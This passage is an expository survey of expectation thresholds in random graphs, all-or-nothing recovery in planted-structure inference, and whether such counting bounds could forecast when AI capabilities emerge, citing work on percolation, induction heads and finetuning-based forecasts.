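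On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. One of them, *Integral and fractional expectation thresholds are equivalent*, claims to prove Talagrand's conjecture in full, replacing the iterated logarithm with a constant. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists a group of papers on Talagrand's expectation thresholds and discrete convexity. The next group is called "The second Kahn–Kalai conjecture with an edge-count bound", so OpenAI also claims progress on that conjecture, which Tran had proved up to a logarithmic factor.

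Fang and Wang have since added a remark that OpenAI's result resolves the conjecture and supersedes theirs, but do not say they checked the proof. By the end of November, no outside mathematician appeared to have published an account of the proof. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings.

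Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have one. That figure does not show whether the equivalence of q and q_f is among them. Even if it is, a person would need to check that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim, because the proof certifies only the statement as written in Lean. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some formalizations in the release appear to prove less than the papers claim, though he had not confirmed this himself.

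None of the errors found so far is known to affect the thresholds manuscript. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign, but all three are in algebraic geometry. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. It does not name them, so this manuscript could be among them.

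Experts have given more attention to another of Talagrand's conjectures. In *AI's solution of Conjecture 9.1* (2026), Park and Talagrand explain a proof that they call "very beautiful" and credit entirely to GPT-6 Astra. A similar explanation of the equivalence proof would do much to settle its status. The claim itself is easy to believe, because Fang and Wang's refinement already gives L = 45 for every property likely to arise in practice. Only the statement for all ℓ with a single constant depends on the unchecked manuscript.

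### What equivalence would give

The 2022 theorem implies the 2019 theorem because q ≤ q_f. If q_f ≤ L·q, the 2019 theorem also implies the 2022 theorem, up to constants. This would give a second proof of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, one that begins with a spread measure.

Linear programming would also locate q for every property, up to a constant. Until now a spread measure always gave a valid upper bound on q, but nobody could be sure that a good one existed. For the property of containing a copy of H, the modified threshold of Mossel and colleagues, which equals q_f, would put q within a factor L of the largest value of

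(N_J(H)/(2·N_J(K_n)))^(1/e(J))

over all subgraphs J of H with at least one edge.

The third consequence concerns a problem Talagrand posed in the 1990s. Let A be a family of subsets of X, and call a subset of X exceptional if it does not lie inside the union of any k members of A. Talagrand's *discrete convexity conjecture* says that for some fixed k and L, the exceptional sets always have an ordinary cover of cost at most 1/2 at density p/L, provided that a random set of density p belongs to A with probability at least 1 − 1/(2k). The name comes from a version for Gaussian measure, in which sums of points replace unions. Dongming Merrick Hua, Antoine Song and Stefan Tudose proved that version earlier in 2026, according to Park.

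The block example shows why one member of A is not enough. Let A consist of the sets that miss at least one block. A random set is in A with probability above 1/2 until p reaches about (log ℓ)/m. For k = 1, the exceptions are the sets that meet every block. These have an ordinary cover of small total weight only up to density 1/m, which is smaller by a factor of about log ℓ. For k = 2, there are no exceptions if there are at least two blocks, because any set is the union of two members of A, one obtained by removing its elements in the first block and the other by removing its elements in the second.

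*A reformulation of the discrete Convexity Conjecture via k-thresholds*, by Ruben Ascoli, Xiaoyu He, Park and Talagrand, describes the conjecture as a Kahn–Kalai bound without the logarithm. The paper defines a k-threshold for each increasing property and shows that the conjecture holds exactly when, for some fixed k ≥ 2, every k-threshold is at most a constant times q. It also proves that k = 2 is enough for several classical structures that span all the vertices.

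The theorem that Tran cited, which Chen Li proved in September 2026, implies the fractional half of the conjecture. Suppose A has probability above 1/2 at density p, and some p-spread random set B never lies inside the union of two members of A. By Li's theorem, B can be placed inside the union of two random sets R₁ and R₂ of density p. Each of R₁ and R₂ is outside A with probability below 1/2, so by the union bound both are in A with positive probability. B then lies inside the union of two members of A, which is a contradiction. The union bound does not require independence, so the possible dependence between R₁ and R₂, which mattered for Tran, does not affect this argument.

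So the exceptions for k = 2 carry no p-spread measure, and duality gives them a weighted cover of cost at most 1/2 at density p/2. If Talagrand's conjecture on q and q_f holds with a constant L, they also have an ordinary cover at density p/(2L), and the discrete convexity conjecture follows with k = 2. Fang and Wang's theorem gives an ordinary cover at density p/(128·log₂*(N + 2)), which depends on the size N of the ground set. Park's theorem gives one at a constant times p/log log(1/p) for small p. Talagrand had stressed independence from N as the essential requirement, and Park's bound meets it, but the density is still not a constant multiple of p.

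## Learning problems in which a count locates the transition

The problems so far concern whether a random set contains a structure, whereas in an inference problem the structure is known to be present and the question is whether the data are enough to determine where it is. In many such problems, expected counts locate the transition, sometimes to within a factor that tends to 1.

### A hidden copy of H

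In *Sharp thresholds in inference of planted subgraphs* (2023), Mossel, Niles-Weed and colleagues hide a uniformly random copy of a graph H among n vertices and add the edges of a random graph G(n,p). An observer sees the union Y and must identify the edges of the hidden copy. The random graph acts as noise, so the task gets harder as p grows.

Y may contain several copies of H, and each is equally likely to be the hidden one. This is because all copies have the same number of edges, so the probability that the rest of Y's edges came from noise is the same whichever copy is hidden. The recovered share is the average fraction of edges in a randomly chosen copy in Y that belong to the hidden copy. The smallest possible mean squared error, divided by the number of edges in H, is 1 minus this share.

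H shows the *all-or-nothing phenomenon* if there is a critical density such that, as n grows, the recovered share tends to 1 at any density a fixed percentage below it and to 0 at any density a fixed percentage above it.

### Counting the wrong cliques

Hide a clique (a complete graph) on 20 vertices among 1,000. It has 190 edges. A wrong clique that shares w vertices with it already has w(w − 1)/2 of its edges, so the expected number of such cliques in Y is

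C(20, w)·C(980, 20 − w)·p^(190 − w(w − 1)/2),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Vertices shared | Expected number at p = 0.5 | Expected number at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10^(−16) | 8 × 10^11 |
| 10 | 9 × 10^(−16) | 1.4 × 10^6 |
| 19 | 0.037 | 22 |

When a 20-vertex clique is hidden in a random graph with 1,000 vertices and edge probability p = 0.5, the expected number of other 20-vertex cliques is below 0.04, so the hidden clique is almost certainly the only one. At p = 0.7 there are about 10^12 others on average, and nine in ten of them share no edge with the hidden one. The expected number of 20-vertex cliques in the random graph alone passes 1 at p = C(1000, 20)^(−1/190), or about 0.605. Mossel and colleagues proved that if the clique size k grows with n, the number of vertices in the graph, the share of the hidden clique that can be recovered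 jumps at the density given by this formula. At p = 1/2 the same count gives a limit on clique size. Solving n^k = 2^(k²/2) gives k = 2·log₂ n, and for large n, smaller hidden cliques cannot be told apart from the random ones.

A large average can be a lottery, as it was for perfect matchings. Hiding a copy removes this difficulty. Let Z(Y) be the number of copies of H in Y, and let E[Z] be its average in G(n,p). The chance of observing Y when there is a hidden copy is

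P(Y) · Z(Y)/E[Z],

where P(Y) is its chance under G(n,p). Graphs with many copies are therefore more likely to appear, in proportion to their number of copies, and a graph with fewer than ε·E[Z] copies appears with probability at most ε. In the earlier example with 1,000 vertices on each side and p = 0.005, the average of 10^266 perfect matchings came from about two graphs in a million. Hiding a perfect matching produces graphs of exactly this rare kind. With probability at least 99 per cent, the observer faces at least 10^264 perfect matchings.

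The hidden matching already covers every vertex, so isolated vertices no longer add a factor of log n. The transition in the inference problem stays at order 1/n, as the counting bound predicts.

### The generalized expectation threshold

Counting copies of all of H can still give the wrong threshold, as it did for the K4 with a tail. Another example is a clique on k = log n vertices with one extra edge attached to each vertex. For large n, the expected number of copies of this graph passes 1 near p = e^(−4), or 0.018, but the expected number of copies of the clique alone passes 1 near p = e^(−2), or 0.135. Almost all the edges belong to the clique, and the jump in recovery comes at 0.135.

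In the second Kahn–Kalai conjecture, the remedy was to take the subgraph with the highest counting bound, which gives p_E(H). Recovery needs a variation because a small subgraph has little effect on the share of edges recovered. For q between 0 and 1, Mossel and colleagues define the *generalized expectation threshold* ψ_q(H) as

the largest p_1M(J) over subgraphs J with at least a fraction q of the edges of H,

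where p_1M(J) is the density at which the expected number of copies of J is 1. At q = 0 this is p_E(H), apart from the use of 1 instead of 1/2 as the required count.

Their main theorem is that the recovered share jumps from all to nothing exactly when ψ_q(H) is asymptotically the same for every q strictly between 0 and 1. The jump then occurs at that common value. The theorem requires H to be dense, with many more than v·log v edges on its v vertices, and to have no vanishingly small part that is very much denser than the rest.

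A graph made of cliques of two sizes shows why a changing ψ_q can prevent the jump. Let H consist of one clique on 2k vertices and four separate cliques on k vertices, again with k = log n. The large clique has half the edges. For large n, the observer can find it up to a density of about e^(−1), or 0.37, but random cliques outnumber the small ones once p passes 0.135. Between these densities the observer can recover about half of H. If there are k small cliques instead of four, the large one has only about 4/k of the edges, so finding it barely changes the fraction of H recovered. The jump is then at 0.135, although p_E(H) is at least 0.37.

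When the hidden graph is small or sparse, the recovered share often has no jump. If a triangle is hidden in noise of density p = c/n, the number of other triangles is approximately Poisson with mean μ = c³/6, so the recovered share is about (1 − e^(−μ))/μ. This is 92 per cent at p = 1/n and still 22 per cent at p = 3/n. For a perfect matching on n vertices, ψ_q is about e/n for every q, but the matching is too sparse for the theorem to apply. At p = 1/n the noise contributes about as many edges as the matching, so even a random half of the observed edges would contain about half of the matching.

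For an arbitrary graph H, Mossel and colleagues still proved one direction. If p is much larger than ψ_q(H) for every fixed q above 0, the recovered share tends to 0. They describe this as an approximate version of the second Kahn–Kalai conjecture, because recovery can fail this completely only if the noise contains something close to a second copy of H. The result has no logarithmic factor.

### Sparse regression

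Such jumps first came to light in a statistical problem. A list of N numbers has k ones and is otherwise zero. Each measurement multiplies the N numbers by random Gaussian weights with variance 1, adds up the results and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, proved that recovery jumps from nothing to everything when the number of measurements passes

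n* = 2k·log(N/k)/log(1 + k/σ²).

The formula also comes from a count of wrong answers. There are C(N, k) candidates for the positions of the ones, and the logarithm of this number is about k·log(N/k). A wrong candidate unrelated to the true one fits n measurements as well as the true one does with probability about (1 + k/σ²)^(−n/2). Multiplying this probability by the number of candidates gives the expected number of wrong ones that fit, which falls to about 1 at n*. With N = 10,000, k = 10 and σ² = 1, there are about 2.7 × 10^33 candidates. Each measurement divides the expected number that still fit by about 3.3, so about 64 measurements reduce it to one. The formula gives a lower figure, 58, because k·log(N/k) slightly underestimates the logarithm of the number of candidates.

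This explains why n* measurements are enough. Reeves and colleagues explain why slightly fewer are useless by bounding the information each measurement can supply. One measurement supplies at most ½·log(1 + k/σ²), and reaches this maximum only if the earlier measurements revealed nothing about the positions. If n* measurements determine the positions, together they supply n* times the maximum, so each must have supplied the maximum. The measurements before the last therefore revealed nothing about the positions.

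They proved the impossibility half for k below N^(1/2 − δ), for any constant δ > 0, and both halves only when k/σ² is above some constant. *It was "all" for "nothing"* (2021) showed, for a class of models without noise, that such a recovery result implies the failure result below it, as long as k is a vanishing fraction of N. When k is a fixed fraction of N and the noise is low, the error drops from one intermediate value to another at a sample size strictly above n*.

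### What the data determine and what an algorithm can find

All these results assume unlimited computing time. In a random graph on a million vertices with p = 1/2, the data determine a hidden clique once it has more than about 40 vertices, but no known efficient algorithm finds cliques much smaller than √n, which is 1,000. The simplest method is to look for vertices with unusually many neighbours, but a member of a 100-vertex clique has only about 50 more neighbours than average, and these counts vary by about 500 by chance.

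Counting wrong answers locates only the first of these limits. Mossel and colleagues note that researchers suspect a gap between the limits in several models with an all-or-nothing jump, but that nobody has proved the gap and the jump are connected. A fast algorithm can also have an all-or-nothing jump. *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Tensor PCA* (2020) cites a proof that approximate message passing, a standard fast method, has one when it looks for certain sparse patterns in a noisy matrix.

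Counting what the training data determine can give a lower bound on the data a neural network needs to succeed. The network may need far more than this, because training is also a particular algorithm.

### A random graph of skills and texts

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) take a language model's overall error as given instead of analysing the training algorithm. They assume that understanding a piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a large set. They also assume that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and that the model's errors on them track its excess loss, the part of its next-word prediction error that a perfect model would avoid. They rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments, to describe how this loss falls as models grow.

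Suppose a model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of the texts. Averages do not show how the mistakes are distributed over skills, since training may have concentrated them on a few. Arora and Goyal therefore allow any set of θN texts out of N, and count the bad cases, in which some fraction α of the skills has more than β times its fair share of the mistakes. There are about 2^(h(θ)N) sets of texts to consider, where h(θ) = −θ·log₂ θ − (1 − θ)·log₂(1 − θ). Each is bad for a given set of skills with probability about 2^(−kθDN), where

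D = αβ·log₂ β + (1 − αβ)·log₂((1 − αβ)/(1 − α)).

If h(θ) < kθD, the expected number of bad cases tends to 0, so by the first-moment bound there are almost surely none.

With eight skills per text and mistakes on 10 per cent of texts, this guarantees that, for at least 80 per cent of the skills, mistakes occur on at most 31 per cent of the texts that need the skill. When mistakes fall to 5 per cent of texts, the 31 per cent bound falls to 17 per cent. The guarantee improves steadily, without a jump. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" for what happens on most tasks.

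Arora and Goyal predict when a model becomes competent on groups of skills only relative to when it becomes competent on single skills. When the excess loss halves, pairs of skills get the guarantee that single skills had before. Under a typical scaling law, the excess loss halves when model and data grow tenfold, so competence on pairs should follow competence on single skills after one tenfold increase, and competence on groups of four after two. The guarantees are lower bounds on competence, so real models could improve faster. Arora and Goyal did not test the prediction quantitatively, though their paper includes one illustrative conversation in which a chatbot combines four language skills in a short text. They add that the theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls within a particular kind of text, such as mathematics.

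*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives a transition from a similar model, a random graph of skills in which two skills are joined when they occur together in some text. A language model can combine m skills if paths connect them all. When each skill has c links on average, a large connected component appears as c passes 1. The fraction γ of skills in it satisfies γ = 1 − e^(−cγ), and m given skills all belong to it with probability γ^m. For a task that needs five skills, this probability is 7 per cent at c = 1.5, 32 per cent at c = 2 and 74 per cent at c = 3. The onset is at c = 1 for every task, but a task that needs many skills would show little improvement until c is well above 1. The curve is smoother if a benchmark mixes tasks that need different kinds of skill. Converting c = 1 into an amount of data requires knowing how often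 skills occur together.

### Percolation in a trained network

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tested a prediction of this type on networks they trained. They invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. An entity such as "man" may occur only with properties of its own class and has direct links to a random 15 per cent of them. A small GPT-type network learned to produce sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and write sentences around given words.

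The network learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy on which verbs can join which subjects and objects jumped from almost zero to perfect. It learned descriptive properties last. Its accuracy on these stayed for a long time at roughly 15 per cent, about what memorizing the observed pairs would allow, then rose to 30 or 35 per cent, which memorization could not explain.

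Lubana and colleagues model this last change as *percolation*, the appearance of a large connected cluster when links form at random. Each observed pair links an entity to a property. Two entities that share a property probably belong to the same class, so the network can infer an unseen pair if a chain of links connects its two members. With |E| entities, |K| properties and link density p, an entity reaches about p|K| properties, and each of these leads to about p|E| entities. A large cluster forms when the product of the two passes 1, at

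p = 1/√(|E||K|),

which corresponds to √(|E||K|) observed pairs. If training reveals pairs at a steady rate, the change should come after a number of steps proportional to √|K| when |E| stays fixed. With four times as many properties, it should come twice as late.

Descriptive accuracy followed this rule. When Lubana and colleagues varied |K| and divided the number of steps by √|K|, the turning points in accuracy coincided across runs, as did those in the probability that the network assigned to valid properties.

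The network's ability to unscramble descriptive sentences departed from this pattern, appearing after a number of steps proportional to |K|^(3/2). Four times as many properties therefore delayed it eightfold. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, this exponent rose from 1.5 to nearly 2, while the exponent for descriptive accuracy stayed at 0.5. They have no explanation, but suspect an interaction with other things the network has to learn for this task.

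Even the successful prediction covers only how the transition moves, not its absolute position. A class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its large cluster should form once about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs are present. The language contains about 24,000 pairs per class, 60 times as many. The timing of the transition therefore also depends on how often the network must be trained on a pair before it learns the link, which the percolation formula does not include.

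*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) models learning as a growing network of concepts. It reports that accuracy on each problem in this model rises in a sharp jump, and that the variance peaks around the jump. In physics, such a peak marks a phase transition. The peak locates the transition only after the learning curve has been measured, whereas the percolation rule makes predictions that can be tested on new runs.

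*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, compares the percolation account with a case that mathematicians can solve, in which a simplified network called linear attention learns to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. If training covers few distinct regression tasks, the network memorizes them, but if it covers many, the network learns to solve new ones. In the theory, learning depends on the number of distinct tasks relative to the input dimension d and the number of training prompts relative to d², so when d doubles, a network needs twice as many tasks and four times as many prompts to reach the same stage of learning.

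## Whether counting could forecast where an AI capability appears

As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have applied the expectation threshold to the capabilities of AI systems. The nearest published works are *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), which use a random graph of skills. They use a count to locate where a large connected component appears. That is a single property, whereas Park and Pham's theorem holds for every increasing property. The comparison below considers what it would take to apply the theorem to a capability. It is untested and does not summarise a published argument.

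### A capability as an increasing property

Let X be the set of ingredients that a model could acquire in training, such as facts, skills or internal circuits. The density p is the probability that a training run acquires a given ingredient. F contains every set of ingredients that is enough for the capability, and its minimal members are the sets that would no longer be enough if any ingredient were removed. The threshold p_c is the density at which half of training runs would produce the capability.

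Experiments with many random seeds are consistent with this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped.

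They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layer in 80 different ways and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most runs scored near zero. At 10 per cent the runs split, and above 20 per cent all 80 scored at least about as well as random guessing. The transition therefore spanned roughly a fourfold increase in the share of questions, about as wide as the transition for a triangle appearing in a random graph.

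Locating such a transition with the theorem also requires a list of the ingredients, which exists in a few artificial settings. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to predict 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in steps, one each time the network learned which inputs mattered for an output. The skill-quantization model in *From Approximation to Emergence* assumes that language models learn in a similar way and that the loss is the total frequency of the skills not yet learned. Under this model, a skill that matters in one prediction out of 100,000 can appear suddenly and hardly change the loss. But nobody has a list of ingredients for a model trained on the web, or an agreed definition of a single ingredient.

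The theorem also assumes that a run acquires each ingredient independently of the others. The experiment with 16 output bits is consistent with this, since different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. In language models, however, some ingredients depend on others. An induction head is a component that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, it promotes B after the next A. It usually relies on a previous-token head, which has to form first. Zhao and colleagues also attribute part of the variation between runs to capabilities competing for limited capacity.

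A forecast based on counting can fail when the ingredients of a capability are dependent. Suppose a capability needs ten ingredients, and a training run acquires each with probability 0.1. If the ingredients are independent, the run acquires all ten with probability 10^(−10). If one underlying structure supplies all ten together, the probability is 0.1.

The non-uniform version of the theorem does not help with this, because it still assumes independence. It does allow each ingredient its own probability, which is useful because models tend to learn common skills before rare ones. De Silva and Gao show that in a random graph with a prescribed number of edges at each vertex, where the edges are dependent, an increasing property need not have a threshold. For perfect matchings, they get around this by fitting a random graph with independent edges inside the dependent one. Doing the same for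 a trained model would require proving that its ingredients almost always include a random set of known density whose members are chosen independently.

The property F must also be increasing, meaning that an extra ingredient never removes the capability. Extra knowledge seldom does this, but training a model to refuse certain requests might. Two reported declines in performance are compatible with an increasing F. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that one 70-million-parameter model partly lost its induction heads late in training, when their score fell from 0.93 to 0.36. That model lost an ingredient. Zhao and colleagues found a counting task on which average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving. Both results show that density need not rise with more training or a larger model.

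The minimal members of F are the hardest part to find. Baherwani and colleagues came close to finding them for the task of continuing a repeated sequence. They copied attention patterns, which determine the earlier words each attention head draws on, from a checkpoint that could do the task into the last checkpoint that could not. This recovered most of the ability, and the task needed both a previous-token head and a copying head. But they copied the patterns of up to 16 heads, and the effect grew with the number of heads, so the smallest sufficient set is still not clear.

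The theorem also gives no useful upper bound if all minimal members share an element, as Christopherson and Baretz showed. In the MMLU experiment, every successful run had to learn the multiple-choice format. If the format counts as a single ingredient, it is a cover by itself, so q is at least 1/2. One would have to take the format as given and apply the theorem to the other ingredients.

### What partial knowledge gives

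In the block example, a capability needs one workable method in each of ℓ areas. Suppose there are 1,000 areas with 1,000 possible methods each, and an analyst has a complete list of methods for only one area. A run acquires a method on that list with probability at most 1000p, so at a density p of 1/100,000 the capability appears in at most 1 per cent of runs. The analyst does not need to know how many other areas there are, because further requirements only make the capability rarer. The bound also holds if methods are not acquired independently, since it only adds up the probabilities of acquiring each one.

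The count from one area shows that the threshold is at least 0.0005. A complete list for ten areas raises this lower bound to 0.00093, provided the ingredients are independent, and lists for all 1,000 areas raise it only to about 0.001. One well-understood area therefore gives a lower bound within a factor of two of the best one obtainable by counting. The true threshold is 0.0073.

However, the list for that area must be complete. If the analyst has found only 1,000 of 5,000 methods, the calculated safe density is five times too high. This is a problem for safety, where the lower bound would be used to argue that a model does not yet have a dangerous capability. Overlooking even one method that is easy to learn could invalidate that argument.

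An upper bound, by contrast, fails if a requirement has been overlooked, because the sets that were supposed to be sufficient are then not sufficient. Undiscovered sufficient sets do not invalidate it, because the spread measure needed to prove the bound can ignore them, and another route to the capability can only lower the threshold.

### How wide the forecast would be

If all the conditions hold and q is known exactly, the theorem puts the threshold between q and K·q·log₂ ℓ. With K = 4 and ℓ = 1000, the upper end is about 40 times the lower. The constant 4 is an idealisation for ℓ of this size. The bound 4.5·q·log₂(2ℓ), which holds for every ℓ, gives a factor of about 49.

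If density is proportional to training compute and compute grows fivefold a year, compute takes log 40/log 5, or about 2.3 years, to cross a 40-fold range. If the count put the lower end at the compute available in January 2027, compute would reach the upper end in the spring of 2029.

| Bound used | Width of the range | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| K = 4, ℓ = 1000 | 40-fold | 2.3 |
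| 4.5·log₂(2ℓ), ℓ = 1000 | 49-fold | 2.4 |
| K = 4, ℓ = 1,000,000 | 80-fold | 2.7 |
| Gap in the block example, ℓ = 1000 | 7.3-fold | 1.2 |

The number of areas hardly matters, since a thousandfold error in ℓ adds only about five months. Better constants would narrow the range, but no bound that holds for every property could bring it below about 1.2 years, because the threshold is 7.3 times q in the block example and almost equal to q for other properties.

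The other assumptions matter more. A tenfold error in q moves the whole range by 1.4 years. If density grew only with the square root of compute, the 2.3 years would become 4.6. Nobody has measured how density depends on compute for a large language model, and a fixed relation may not exist. Also, unless q is below about 1/49, the upper end is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

### The record of empirical forecasting

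The debate about sudden capabilities began with a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who collected tasks on which small language models performed no better than chance and larger ones did much better. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives arithmetic and college-level exams as examples, and stresses that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict the jumps. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), a project in which 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks had found similar jumps, although performance on most tasks improved smoothly.

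In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from the choice of measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their point that exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of each correct token, or piece of text, improves smoothly. For a ten-digit answer, if accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance that the whole answer is correct rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent.

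This explains only some of the cases. Zhao and colleagues found that their runs still split into two groups when they measured loss instead of accuracy. Lubana and colleagues object that a smooth measure may not track progress on the task. When the correct answer to a sum is 21, a measure based on the distance between digits gives 22 and 11 the same score, although 22 is much closer. Anyone who needs the whole answer also still wants to know when models will get it right.

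Later work tried to predict the onset. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started from the observation that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples shift the onset further. They trained checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on varying numbers of examples, D, and fitted the pretraining loss at which performance begins to rise with the formula

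E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C.

They then extrapolated to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt and compared the result with the performance of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks the error was below 0.1 nats, their unit of loss.

They also withheld the later checkpoints to test how far ahead the method works. It succeeded using checkpoints trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model with the ability on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the other two benchmarks the factors were 1.9 and 2.3. If training compute grows fivefold a year, these results correspond to leads of about five to 11 months. Many predictions from weaker checkpoints failed, and on GSM8K one failure fell between two successes.

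Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. None of the LLaMA 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, could solve the difficult coding problems in the APPS benchmark. The method predicted that this ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The loss at that size is only 0.15 nats lower than that of the largest LLaMA 2 model, so an error of 0.1 nats would change the predicted size by a factor of roughly two to three.

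Data statistics give a longer lead for one capability. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads form after about

574,000·B^0.63·C^0.38

tokens, where B is the number of text passages in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. The formula needs no information from the training run itself. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed onsets, for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, though Aoyama and colleagues fitted its constants to observed onsets, so this is partly a measure of fit. Whether the heads form at all depends on how often pairs of tokens recur in the data. With passages of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed.

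This formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe, working alone with two-layer networks, tried to predict the differences between runs. In 30 networks that differed only in their random seed, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head reached a fixed strength about 975 steps before induction appeared. Forecasts made at that moment, with intervals 300 steps wide, were correct for all 15 networks held back for testing. A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

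Howe then looked for conditions in which the rule fails. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not develop induction. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of copying behaviour. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the 975-step gap, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the signal appears. This held in all five new runs with another learning rate.

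The ratio gives a range only 1.23-fold wide, compared with 40-fold for the theorem, but the warning comes only after about 84 per cent of the wait. Howe registered the predictions in advance, though in his own repository. He also notes that, for the largest models, most worrying capabilities have no known precursor, and a laboratory usually has one training run and no comparable runs in which the capability cannot form.

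Predicting when a component forms may not be enough to predict when a model learns a task that uses it. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size does not affect when induction heads form. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on continuing a repeated sequence. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did. These results do not contradict each other, because the first study measured a head's attention score and the second measured whether the model answered one prompt correctly. But a forecast of when induction heads form would not have correctly predicted when the models learned the task.

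Two broader proposals have a similar limitation. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* reports that a measure of data complexity accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in the onset of 12 capabilities, but forecasting a new capability would require knowing its complexity in advance. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives a bound on the onset from a rate of convergence. If a model's score for a statement approaches 1 with an error of at most a·λ^(−α) at scale λ, the score is at least τ once λ reaches (a/(1 − τ))^(1/α). With a = 1 and τ = 0.9, that scale is 100 if α is 0.5 and 10,000 if α is 0.25. A forecast would therefore need an accurate value of α, which may be hard to measure before the capability is visible.

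### Whether the missing knowledge can be found

Induction is the best evidence that a capability's onset can be forecast in principle. Its main parts are known, its timing can be predicted from the training settings, and a precursor appears before it in each run. Simple counts may also indicate how hard a task is to learn. In a version of Baherwani and colleagues' task with 32 input bits, networks learned patterns that used very few or nearly all of the inputs, but not those in between. There are only 32 ways to choose one input out of 32, but about 601 million ways to choose 16.

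The practical objection to counting is that nobody knows the minimal sets for the capabilities people most want to forecast. Forecasting the ability to find and exploit a new software vulnerability, for example, would require a complete list of methods for at least one necessary step. A researcher who knew the ingredients well enough to list them could also monitor a training run for them, as Howe did, and get a much narrower forecast.

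Counting could still rule out a capability before training begins, whereas a precursor appears only late in the wait for that capability. This makes the lower bound the more promising half of the theorem, especially for narrow capabilities whose requirements researchers understand well. For broader abilities, extrapolating existing trends may be enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds significant jumps on specific tasks, but observes that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps.
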